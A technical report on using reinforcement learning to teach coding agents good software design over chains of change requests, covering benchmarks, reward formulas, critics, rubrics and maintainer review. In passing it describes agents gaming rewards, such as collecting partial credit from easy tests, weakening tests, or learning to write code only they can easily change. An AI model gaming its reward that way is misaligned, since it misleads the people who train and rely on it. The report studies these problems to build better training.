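Here $A$ is 1 if the original code passes all the tests and an empty workspace passes none, and 0 otherwise. $S$ grows with the amount of code and the number of outside packages. $N$ is the number of functions, and $R$ counts the pairs in which one function can reach the other through calls, including each function paired with itself. For 100 functions, $C$ is 0.01 if none calls another and 1 if each can reach all the others.

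The aim is to avoid projects that are collections of unrelated parts. But the score also rises when the code is more tangled, so the revised projects are unsuitable as examples of good design. They did work well as training tasks. An open model trained to imitate successful runs went from 23.8 to 46.4 percent on NL2Repo-Bench, which also tests building whole projects. The same training without the revisions brought it to 41.3 percent.

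| Source | Cost | Scale so far | Answer in the training data? | Freedom to choose the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit histories | About $20 to build one task, more to filter or chain them | 45,320 single tasks (OpenSWE), 98 chained milestones (SWE-Milestone) | Often, along with the project's later versions | Limited, since the architecture already exists |
| Written by hand | Expert time for every problem | 36 problems with 196 checkpoints (SlopCodeBench) | Not while the problems stay private | Full |
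| Written by a model | Model calls and checking | 36,000 single repairs (Socratic-SWE), over 500 one-step changes (MaintainBench) | Often for the starting code, rarely for the change | Depends on the starting code and how much the request prescribes |
| Reproducing a program | Little for grading, up to $2,600 for a long run | 25 programs (MirrorCode), 200 (ProgramBench), 10,159 projects (RepoFactory) | Often | Full in MirrorCode and ProgramBench, but with no later changes |

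None of the large collections links its tasks into sequences. The most practical way to get thousands of sequences is probably to have models write them, using commit histories as a guide to what users really ask for, and have people check a sample. Hand-written sequences are too scarce to be the only training data, but they would make a good private test set.

### Constructing a sequence

The builder of a training task first has to choose the starting code. An empty directory leaves every decision to the agent, while an existing project is closer to most professional work but already has an architecture. Size also matters, because dividing the code well helps little when the agent can read all of it, as in SWE-Maintain's small projects. Starting some episodes from working but badly organised code that an agent wrote earlier would let the model practise redesign, which agents seem to neglect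 more than planning ahead.

The number of changes depends on how soon a better design should save more work than it adds. The exporter example needs at least four, but fewer would do if each change saved more work. Longer sequences take more compute and fail more often, because one early mistake can ruin all the later work. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving the agent's conversation and software environment partway through a run and starting several new attempts from that point. In RL on long coding tasks, this beat ordinary GRPO by 13.9 points and cut the time per training step by 39.5 percent. A branch at the start of a new requirement needs only the code, not the conversation that SPROUT also restores.

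A change request must not depend on a feature that a later request adds. Some requests should be equally easy with any sensible design. If every request penalizes the same shortcut, the agent learns to avoid only that shortcut.

At each step, the agent should see only the current request. It can look for signs of what might change, as a programmer would, but the task description shouldn't list future requirements or recommend a structure.

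Between requests, the builder keeps the agent's files but clears the conversation, as SlopCodeBench does. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes online shopping tasks that also keep the files and clear the transcript between sessions. Each of its coding tasks is a single repair, so none of them adds new requirements.

Hidden tests should run the program from outside, through its commands or network requests, so that different designs can pass. When the task is to write a library, the task's builder has to specify the few functions that outside code will call, but can leave the rest of the design to the model. Tests also have to be strict enough to reject wrong programs. In ProgramBench, a trivially wrong program passed 18.5 percent of the generated tests on average, and adding an automatic check for weak tests cut this to 3.7 percent.

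As in SWE-Maintain, the builder should run a reference solution through the whole sequence and retire any tests that a later requirement contradicts. Otherwise an agent will lose reward for correctly meeting the later requirement.

The builder can also check whether the sequence rewards design by preparing two first versions that pass the same tests, one hard-coded and one well divided, and having the same agent continue from each several times. If the well-divided version doesn't lead to more passing tests or less work, training on that sequence can't teach the agent to prefer it.

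### Five requirements for the exporter

Here is a possible sequence for the exporter, written as a command-line tool:

1. `export march.json --format csv` prints a sales report as CSV, and `--format html` prints it as an HTML table.
2. `--region north` limits the export to one region.
3. `--format xlsx` writes an Excel file in which numbers stay numbers. All existing options must work with it.
4. If there is nothing to export, the tool prints an error message and exits with code 2.
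5. The German office, which is the only user of the CSV files, needs decimal commas, with semicolons between cells. The website needs thousands separators and two decimal places. Excel files stay as they are.

The second and fourth requests are about equally easy with either design. The third causes trouble for an agent that put the region filter into the line that turns values into text, and then adds Excel as a special case:

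```python
def export(report, fmt, region=None):
    if fmt == "xlsx":
        return write_xlsx(report.rows)
    rows = [[str(v) for v in row] for row in report.rows
            if region in (None, row[0])]
    ...
```

The Excel branch skips the filter, so a file meant to contain only northern sales contains every region. A hidden test that combines `--region north` with `--format xlsx` catches this. The agent can copy the filter into the Excel branch, or filter the rows first and then convert the values separately for each format.

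The fifth request is harder for an agent that only copied the filter. In its code, CSV and HTML still share the line that turns numbers into text, but the two formats now need different text. Changing that line to suit CSV breaks HTML, and adding more conditions will make the next request harder still. An agent that separated the formats at the third request only has to change how numbers are written in two places. The builder also has to replace the earlier CSV and HTML tests that expect the old separators and number formats.

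The program is so small that a current agent could probably manage all of this with either design. With only two such changes, a careful first version would also save barely more work than it added. For real training, the program should be larger, and more of the later requests should depend on its structure.

A poorly designed task can reveal later changes, as in "Print the report as CSV. We will add HTML, Excel and PDF later." The agent then only has to follow the hint. Leaving out the second sentence isn't enough if the sequence goes on to ask for HTML, Excel, PDF and XML in turn. Over thousands of similar tasks, the agent would learn to expect every program to need more formats. It might then build a system of interchangeable exporters for a script that will only ever print one table, and the training would never correct this.

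To prevent this, builders can write several continuations of the same first request. One might add formats, another might read the data from a database instead of a file, and a third might only fix rounding and error messages. The agent can't tell from the first request which continuation it will get. Preparing for new formats then helps only if enough of the continuations add them, so the mix of continuations determines how much the model learns to prepare. Builders could base the mix on how often real projects of that kind change in each way.

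### Why large systems are harder

Good architecture matters most in large systems, but those are the hardest to turn into training tasks, partly because they are slow to build. If a model makes ten attempts at a sequence of five requests, the trainers have to build and test the software at least 50 times. At half an hour per build, that is 25 hours of machine time for one task in a training set of thousands. Even evaluating one model on all seven SWE-Milestone projects costs about $500. RepoFactory's filters keep costs down, but they also exclude many systems made up of several services, where the API between services matters a great deal.

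Many projects also lack thorough tests. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* notes that grading a change is easy when a comprehensive set of tests already exists. But in a sample of 100 projects from ProgramBench, the developers' tests ran only 56.8 percent of the lines on average. Tests written by agents ran 79.7 percent on average, but only 46.7 percent for the video tool FFmpeg, one of the largest programs. An agent that reorganises a poorly tested system can break a lot of behaviour without losing any reward, which could teach it to reorganise carelessly.

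A project's history can also be missing or incomplete. Many large systems belong to companies that don't publish their code. Public projects often merge each pull request as a single commit, which leaves the intermediate steps out of the main history. Developers may also never have written down why they rejected another design.

Some needs aren't in any specification. Suppose the payroll department has a script that reads the third column of the exporter's CSV file. The exporter's developers don't know about the script and no test covers it, but moving that column would stop people from getting paid. Experienced programmers learn to ask who uses a file before they change it. A builder can plant a need like this where the agent could find it, such as in a script in another directory or a message from a simulated colleague. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes environments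 that combine a code editor with a chat program like Slack, so that a request for a different feature can arrive while the agent is still working. Agents could learn from such tasks to look for hidden users, though the builder still has to invent each hidden user.

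## Rewarding a design by how later changes go

Once an episode contains several changes, trainers can score a design by how well the later changes go, without having to define good design in advance. If the Excel and German-number requests go smoothly on top of an agent's first exporter, trainers give the first version part of the reward.

### The return over a chain of tasks

Take a chain of $N$ requests. Let $s_k$ be the share of hidden tests that the code passes after request $k$, and $c_k$ the effort that request took, in hours or tokens. In RL, the return is the total reward from a given point onwards. For the change that answers request $i$, it could be

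$$G_i = \sum_{k=i}^{N} \gamma^{\,k-i}\,(s_k - \beta c_k)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of effort and $\gamma$ sets how much later results count. The sum starts at $i$ because a change can't affect results that came before it.

In the earlier exporter example, the quick design took 2 hours and then 3 hours per change, while the careful one took 6 hours and then 1 hour per change. Suppose all tests pass, $\beta$ is 0.02 and $\gamma$ is 1. If the episode ends after the first version, the quick design earns 0.96 and the careful one 0.88. If five changes follow, the quick design earns 6 − 0.34 = 5.66 and the careful one 6 − 0.22 = 5.78.

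RL usually sets the discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 so that distant rewards count less. Here, the careful design stays ahead over five changes only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.71, so a lower value can reward short-sighted design.

No request follows the last one, so the design the agent chose for it is never tested. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) describes the same gap in a different kind of training. Its agent saves reusable skills as it works through a chain of tasks. A skill earns a bonus if the agent uses it in a later task and succeeds, so skills from the last task can't earn one. Varying the number of requests at least keeps a coding agent from knowing when it can safely take a shortcut.

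### Who makes the later changes

In the simplest arrangement, one agent handles every request in one long episode, and the model is trained on everything it wrote. This is closest to real maintenance, and it lets the agent practise redesigning its code partway through. But a high return can come from either a good first version or skilful work on a bad one.

The agent in training writes the first version of the code, and a second agent, whose weights never change, makes the later changes. The first agent's reward is the second agent's success. Keeping the second agent fixed separates the quality of the design from skill at changing it. Wang and colleagues evaluated code this way in MaintainBench. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) describes training with the same kind of reward, though not for software design. One model writes several pieces of structured advice, a frozen model attempts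 the task with each, and GRPO makes the more useful advice more likely. For design, the starting code would take the place of the advice.

Trainers can also compare two designs directly. They take two first versions that pass the same tests, say the one-function exporter and the modular one, and have the same agent carry out the same $m$ later tasks on both. The reward for design A is then

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(s_j^A - s_j^B\right)$$

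and the reward for design B is $-D$. This resembles the paired experiment in SWE-Maintain, except that an agent wrote both versions. It only works if the model produces designs that really differ. If both versions are one large function, $D$ is mostly noise.

### SWE-CI and EvoScore

In March 2026, Chen, Xu and colleagues published the benchmark *SWE-CI*, which proposed a score for long sequences of changes. They started with 4,923 Python projects on GitHub that had more than 500 stars, at least three years of maintenance and a test suite. They searched each project's history for stretches in which the outside packages it used stayed the same, so that a single software environment would work throughout. The code at the start of a stretch is the base, and the code at the end is the target.

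The researchers dropped stretches with fewer than 1,000 changed lines, which left 8,311 pairs of base and target. They could build a working environment for 1,458 of these. They then kept only the pairs where the target's tests also ran on the base code and the number of passing tests differed by at least five between the two. Of the remaining 137 pairs, they chose the 100 with the longest histories. These come from 68 projects, and the base and target are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

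The agent works in up to 20 rounds instead of receiving those commits one by one. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five urgent requirements. A "programmer" agent, normally using the same model, implements them, and the benchmark runs the tests. The requirements therefore depend on the code so far, and unfinished work can reappear in a later round.

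After each round, the benchmark counts the tests that the current code passes. If that number is $x$, and the base passes $b$ tests and the target $t$, the score for the round is

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x-b}{t-b} & \text{if } x \ge b \\[2ex] \dfrac{x-b}{b} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the base passes 100 tests and the target passes 150, code that passes 130 scores 0.6 and code that passes 80 scores −0.2. The score depends only on the total number of passing tests, so an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others gets the same score as one that does nothing.

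EvoScore is a weighted average of the scores $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_N$ from the $N$ rounds:

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

Here $\gamma$ is at least 1, so later rounds count more, unlike in the usual RL return. Suppose one agent scores 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 over three rounds, and another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their plain averages are 0.67 and 0.63, so the first agent looks slightly better. With $\gamma = 2$, the weights are 2, 4 and 8:

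$$\frac{2(1.0)+4(0.7)+8(0.3)}{14} \approx 0.51 \qquad \frac{2(0.5)+4(0.6)+8(0.8)}{14} = 0.70$$

In this example, the ranking reverses once $\gamma$ passes about 1.1. The choice of $\gamma$ matters even more in long runs. Over 20 rounds with $\gamma = 2$, the final round makes up half the score.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Newer models always beat older ones from the same company, and the Claude Opus models did best. Most models got through all rounds without a single regression on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Opus models managed it on more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Most models fully reached the target on fewer than half of the tasks. (All of these models date from early 2026 or before.)

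When the researchers raised $\gamma$, the MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models fell in the rankings, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. The researchers suspect the companies train for different things. But a model that fixes the easy tests early and then gets stuck will also fall, whatever its design, and the models made most of their progress in the first four rounds.

On tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models scored higher than the human code on Pylint, which checks coding conventions, but all 20 scored lower on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues see this as a failure to invest in structure. They may be right, but they told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, which discourages that investment. Both agents could also read the tests,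 so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model designs for requirements it can't see.

EvoScore was proposed for evaluation. No published work from 2026 appears to train a coding agent on it, or on any other reward based on how later changes to the agent's own code turn out.

### The nearest training experiment

*WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) came closest. It links related pull requests from real projects into small graphs that show which change depends on which, and turns each graph into one task. It has 3,200 tasks for training and 300 for testing, in six languages.

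Their reward limits the credit for a change to the credit for the changes it depends on. If $\ell_v$ is the share of tests passed for change $v$, its credit is

$$c_v = \min\Big(\ell_v,\ \min_{u \in \text{prerequisites of } v} c_u\Big)$$

Suppose Excel export depends on separating number formats, and the agent passes all the Excel tests but only 40 percent of the number-format tests. The two pass rates average 0.7, but each change gets a credit of 0.4. The average credit over all changes makes up half the reward. The other half combines the plain pass rate, a bonus for solving everything and a penalty for regressions.

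Li and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per task on two open models, with 4 and 35 billion parameters, that they had already trained on successful runs. A pass/fail reward added at most 0.7 points to the share of tasks solved. Their own reward added 3.7 and 4.3 points, which was 2.0 and 2.6 more than rewarding the plain pass rate did. Training in stages, from simple graphs to complex ones, added about a point. If they did this only with their own reward, that reward's advantage over the plain pass rate is smaller than 2.0 and 2.6 points.

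The experiment shows that credit for dependencies can help training. It doesn't test whether rewarding a design by how later changes go improves design, because the agent gets one description of the whole task, submits one patch, and never has to build on its earlier decisions to meet a new request.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Such a reward is noisy, because whether a later change succeeds depends on much more than the design. The 5.6-point loss in SWE-Maintain gives an idea of how small the effect can be. To detect a difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with independent sets of runs, each set needs

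$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With success rates near 50 percent,

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5}{0.056^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

GRPO typically compares about eight rollouts of a task. If four use one design and four the other, the standard error of the difference is about 35 points, six times the effect.

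A single update doesn't have to be statistically significant, though. Training averages over thousands of tasks, so a weak preference can add up if the same habit helps on many of them. The noisier the reward, the more updates this takes.

The number of runs needed falls with the square of the difference. A 20-point difference needs about 100 runs per design, and a 30-point difference only 44, so it helps to choose sequences in which structure matters a lot. Longer chains may help too, since in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* the loss on new tests grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third.

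### Pairing

Some tasks are easy with any design and others are hopeless with any design. Giving both designs the same later tasks removes this source of noise. If a share $d$ of the pairs split, meaning that only one of the two runs succeeds, the number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates. With 1,996 pairs, the 95 percent interval for SWE-Maintain's loss runs from 4.1 to 7.2 points. That implies that roughly 13 percent of pairs split, in which case about 310 pairs would be enough to detect a 5.6-point difference. This means 620 runs in total instead of 2,500.

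GRPO already provides part of this benefit because all the rollouts in a group attempt the same task. Pairing also gives both designs the same later requests. If one exporter got the Excel request and the other got a request to reword an error message, the comparison would not show which design was better.

To do this, trainers have to save each design together with its environment and start several runs from it. The system that Liu and colleagues built for SPROUT can do this efficiently. It runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and, after each turn, saves only the parts of the disk that changed, so many runs can branch off the same state without affecting one another. It doesn't save the contents of memory, so the agent can't leave any program running between turns, a restriction that would be awkward for software such as web servers.

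SPROUT's training groups have a suitable structure, with two independent attempts and three branches from each. But its branches retry the same task. For design training, they would start from the finished first version and continue with a new request.

### Partial scores

For a given average, pass/fail scores have the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1. If each run is instead scored by the share of tests it passes, and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, comparing the designs takes a quarter as many runs, provided the average difference between them stays the same.

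Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used partial scores for a practical reason. They were training a 122-billion-parameter model on long tasks in a command-line terminal, where a single batch of rollouts takes hundreds of hours of machine time. Their first attempt, with a pass/fail reward, never beat the starting model. Rewarding the number of checks passed instead, along with other changes, raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4 to 64.0 percent. The set of tasks also changed with the reward, so the partial reward may not account for the whole gain.

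The drawback of partial scores is that agents can collect points from easy tests. Li and colleagues found that the plain pass rate exceeded their dependency-based score by 10.5 points on average, because agents often passed tests for a later change without finishing the change it depended on. In a chain of requests, dozens of easy tests could outweigh the few that depend on the design. Mehta and colleagues cancel all partial credit after a single regression, which makes the reward noisier again.

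### A learned value estimate

A third option is to train a critic, a second model that predicts the reward still to come in an unfinished episode. Training then compares the actual result with the prediction. If a critic could correctly predict from the two exporters that the modular one will do better, the model could learn from a single run of each. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is older than GRPO, uses a critic.

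Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by how closely its average update points in the right direction ($c$, at most 1) and by how noisy the updates are ($\nu$). With $B$ rollouts per update, the expected match with the right direction is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

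Suppose a critic has some bias but less noise, with $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while group comparison has no bias but more noise, with $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 64 rollouts, the critic's updates score 0.50 and those from group comparison score 0.25. With 4,096 rollouts, group comparison scores higher, at 0.90 to the critic's 0.79, because more rollouts reduce noise but not bias.

The experiments followed this pattern. On terminal tasks with up to 64 turns, PPO still outperformed GRPO with 512 rollouts per update, and GRPO matched it only at 2,048, the largest number tested. Each setting had only one training run. Wei and colleagues also show that the upper limit on the noise grows with episode length. Chains of software changes are long and expensive to run, so batches will be small, which favours a critic.

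Other researchers disagree about whether a critic can be good enough. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) prefers PPO to GRPO for long coding tasks, partly because a critic can use information during training that the agent doesn't have, such as test results. *One to More, More to One* (2026) argues that a critic is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of a long run, and compares groups of eight runs instead. Another objection is that a critic needs extra computing resources. In T1, it was as large as the model being trained.

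For design training, the critic could be told which requests are coming while the agent isn't. Wei and colleagues explain that information hidden from the agent adds no bias to the baseline if, given what has happened so far, it doesn't depend on the agent's next action. A list of requests fixed in advance meets this condition, but test results from the agent's own run don't, because they depend on what it does next.

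A critic that has seen few long chains may also learn to score code by how tidy it looks. The agent would then learn to write tidy-looking code until enough later results had corrected the critic.

### Finding the decision that mattered

Suppose an agent divides the exporter well, handles three requests and then breaks everything with a careless edit in the fourth. Ordinary GRPO gives every step in the run the same advantage, so the good design is penalised along with the bad edit. *The Verification Horizon* names this credit assignment problem as an open question for agents that build whole repositories, where the result depends on many decisions.

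Using the return $G_i$ for each change helps a little, since the fourth change no longer gets credit or blame for the first three. But the comparison within GRPO is then unfair, because by the fourth request eight rollouts have produced eight different codebases, and a high score may just mean that the agent had better code to work with. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that GRPO uses one baseline for the whole run, while the least noisy baseline is the expected reward from the current state. Fixing this would require either a critic or several runs branching from the same code.

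*SWE-MILE* gives credit to single steps. A second copy of the environment repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests after each one, and a step earns reward when tests start to pass and loses it when they break. This adds only about two seconds to a run. Steps that came earlier get a share of the credit, which shrinks with distance:

$$0.2 \times 0.9^{\,u-t}$$

for a step $t$ and a test result at step $u$. That works for a search that leads to an edit ten steps later, which gets about 7 percent. A design decision 100 steps before the Excel request would get about 0.0005 percent. For a chain of changes, the credit should shrink with the number of requests in between, not with the number of steps.

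*MURPHY* (2025) has the model make several attempts to improve each failed answer, forming a tree, and gives each answer the best reward found anywhere below it. This suits tasks where one correct program is enough. For design, it would give a bad first version full credit even if only one in ten continuations succeeded. The average reward over the continuations better measures how easy the code is to extend.

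### What an episode costs

The table shows how many agent runs one training task needs if it consists of a first version and four later requests. The counts for the second agent and the paired designs include three repeats of the later work to reduce noise.

| Arrangement | First versions compared | Repeats of the later work | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long episode | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| Fixed second agent | 8 | 3 | 104 |
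| Paired designs | 2 | 3 | 26 |

Standard single-task training needs eight attempts at each task, and each attempt can be long. Chen and colleagues used more than 10 billion tokens to run 20 models on 100 tasks, or about 5 million per attempt if each model tried each task once. Eight attempts at one such task would use about 40 million tokens and contribute to a single training update.

Using a small second agent reduces the compute needed for the later work, and the runs on different designs can take place in parallel. Trainers can also stop runs early and predict their outcomes. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model judge unfinished runs against a list of criteria for each task, drawn from earlier successes and failures. Training on these predictions used 52.7 percent fewer tokens than training on complete runs, and the resulting model scored slightly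 higher, at 51.6 percent compared with 49.7 percent.

But when two runs differed in their real reward, the prediction ranked them correctly only about 60 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. And the criteria describe habits that help with the current task, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. It is harder to predict how well a design will accommodate four unknown requests, and a trainer would need many complete chains to check those predictions.

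### Separating design from correctness

A reward for later changes also depends on whether the first change was correct. In SWE-Maintain, two thirds of the later tasks that built on an agent's own work started from code that already failed earlier tests. In 38 percent of these later tasks, the code ran but did the wrong thing, and in another 28 percent, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task. A reward based on such chains of tasks would mostly teach agents to get the first change right, a useful skill that ordinary test rewards teach more efficiently.

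To reward design, trainers should compare only first versions that pass all the current tests. The signal may then be very weak, since the loss in SWE-Maintain disappeared in such cases. Measuring effort doesn't help much either, because when an agent solved a task from both starting points, it used only about 3 percent more tokens when it started from its own code. In small projects like these, there might be almost no difference to reward. Thoughtworks measured a large saving after splitting up one huge file, which suggests that larger codebases would give a stronger signal.

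### The second agent's habits

If the second agent is fixed, training rewards whatever designs that agent finds easy to change. An agent that always reads whole files will do well with many small files, while an agent that sees only the first few search results might do better if everything is in one place. A weak model may be confused by an arrangement of modules that an experienced programmer would find clear, and the agent in training would then learn to avoid that arrangement.

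The second agent's strength also matters. If it can add Excel support to any exporter, both designs get full marks, and if it can't add it to either, both get nothing. Trainers learn most when the second agent succeeds about half the time, so as the first agent improves, they will have to make the requests harder or replace the second agent, though replacing it also changes what the reward measures.

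Measuring effort instead of success has the same problem. In SWE-Maintain, OpenHands used a median of 19 percent more tokens when it built on its own code, although the agent systems as a whole showed almost no difference. Wang and colleagues also count how many lines the second model changes, which would favour designs that suit a model that tends to make small edits.

Using the same agent throughout has a similar weakness, since a model can learn to write code that only it can easily change. The best protection is probably to draw the second agent at random from several models and agent frameworks, and to keep one of them out of training. If later changes also become easier for the held-out agent, the improvement in the design doesn't depend on one model's habits. A sample of changes made by human programmers would be a stronger check, but far too slow to use as a reward.

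## Grading design quality directly

By the estimates in the previous section, scoring a design by its later changes takes 26 to 104 agent runs for each training task. Grading the code at the end of a single task takes only the eight attempts and a grade for each. But the trainers then have to decide in advance what good code looks like, and the grade is useful only if it predicts how easy the code will be to change later.

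### Static measures as penalties

A static measure is a number that a program can compute from code without running it, such as cyclomatic complexity or the share of duplicated lines. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes RL for Lumen Outpost, a coding model that the company built on the open model Kimi K2.6. Cosine lowered the reward, even for a patch that did its job, for four kinds of fault:

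- unnecessary branches, deep nesting and over-engineering
- new code that repeats what an existing function already does
- unused variables, unused imports and other dead code
- departures from the conventions of the surrounding code

It also rewarded small patches, reuse of existing code and a good fit with the surrounding architecture. The graders work on a reconstructed copy of the codebase because many faults can't be seen in the patch alone. For example, an Excel exporter with its own date-formatting function looks fine unless the grader can see that another file already has one.

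Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.6 on Slop-Bench, Cosine's own benchmark (not SlopCodeBench). Cosine also gives the gain as about 28 percent, so the score must have risen from roughly 20 to 26 percent. The announcement doesn't include results for the same training without the penalties, so some of the gain may come from the extra RL. The benchmark and the penalties may also reflect the same company's idea of good code. The result suggests that a model can learn to avoid the penalized faults, but complexity and verbosity were weak predictors of later failures in CodeThread.

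### Rubrics applied by a model

A rubric can include things that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether new code is in the right module. For SWE-1.5, Teo and colleagues at Cognition used three kinds of graders, often all in the same environment. Ordinary tests checked correctness, rubrics covered code quality and the general approach, and an agent with a web browser tried out the finished product. Senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the environments.

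Cognition has said less about how it grades quality in its later models. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports many more environments and better data, but also that staff saw the model overthink and check its own work too much. For SWE-2, released in September 2026, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, $C$ is what the run cost, and $\lambda_e$ is a price that depends on the effort setting. This formula has no separate term for quality. A rubric could still affect $S$, if a patch has to meet it to count as a success, but among successful runs the cheapest one earns the most.

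Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a model write them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository for up to 30 turns and wrote a list of criteria for the issue at hand. The criteria came in four groups:

- **File change:** the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the issue asks.
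- **Integrity:** the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things on a large scale or refactor broadly.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). GPT-5 then read each patch, without running it, and gave every criterion a mark $s_i$ of 0 or 1. The score is the weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

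To test the rubrics, the researchers had two older open models attempt each SWE-bench Verified issue 16 times and kept the highest-scoring patch. The table shows how many issues the chosen patches solved, as judged by the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-Coder-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| By a model's opinion, without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
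| By rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| With the hidden tests (best possible) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

So the rubrics were fairly good at recognising correct patches. Patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric are more relevant to design. In a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5 judged that 54 percent of the criteria these patches failed were useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46 percent were redundant, too specific or at odds with the issue. If the scores were used as a reward, almost half the failed criteria on such patches would lower it for no good reason.

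The developers' own patches averaged above 0.8, but they too lost marks for file changes, because the rubrics were sometimes stricter than the developers about where to edit.

### Learned reward models

Picking the best of 16 finished patches is easier than supplying a reward. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SWE-RM* with a reward model, a model trained to give scores. They collected agents' runs, labelled each by whether its patch passed the tests, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the run and answer yes or no. The probability of "yes" is the score. Using this score to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0 to 74.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

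Two early versions of the reward model were about equally good at this kind of choice, adding 4.7 and 4.5 points. In RL, the model trained with the first version improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The researchers found two differences between them:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring a random solved run above a random unsolved one (AUC) | 0.764 | 0.669 |
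| Average gap between the score and the share of runs actually solved (calibration error) | 0.077 | 0.210 |

A selector only has to identify the best patch. In RL, every attempt's score changes the model, so inaccurate scores for the other patches also harm training.

Shum and colleagues then added the score from their finished reward model to the test result:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{score} & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + \text{score} & \text{if the agent didn't finish} \\ 0 + \text{score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

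A smaller open model trained with this reward reached 54.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent with tests alone. The combination also gained 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. A poorly calibrated reward model lowered scores on those four by 8 to 15 points compared with tests alone.

Both this study and the one on rubrics relied mainly on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks in training. Contamination matters less here because the studies compare graders rather than models.

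SWE-RM learned from test results, so it estimates whether code works and should give both exporters about the same score. A reward model for design would need other labels, probably many, such as maintainers' decisions or the results of later changes. When Shum and colleagues trained on 500 examples, the calibration error was 0.481, compared with 0.067 for 100,000 examples. Selection worked reliably only above about 20,000 examples. If each label required running an agent on four later tasks, 25,000 labels would require 100,000 agent runs, though trainers could reuse the finished model for many training runs.

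### Asking the maintainers

A project's maintainers are the obvious judges of whether a change belongs in it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) first compared tests with this kind of judgement on a small scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38 percent, plus or minus 19 points, of 18 real tasks from two large projects. METR then checked the patches for missing functionality, poor test coverage, missing documentation, formatting problems and other quality faults, and counted a patch as ready to merge only if it had none. Code that passed the tests was often not ready to merge.

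The larger follow-up is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had merged years before. They didn't know where each patch came from.

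The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the original patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted, for example, gets 50 percent. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test-based score, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, but also for breaking other code or not really fixing the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write mergeable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

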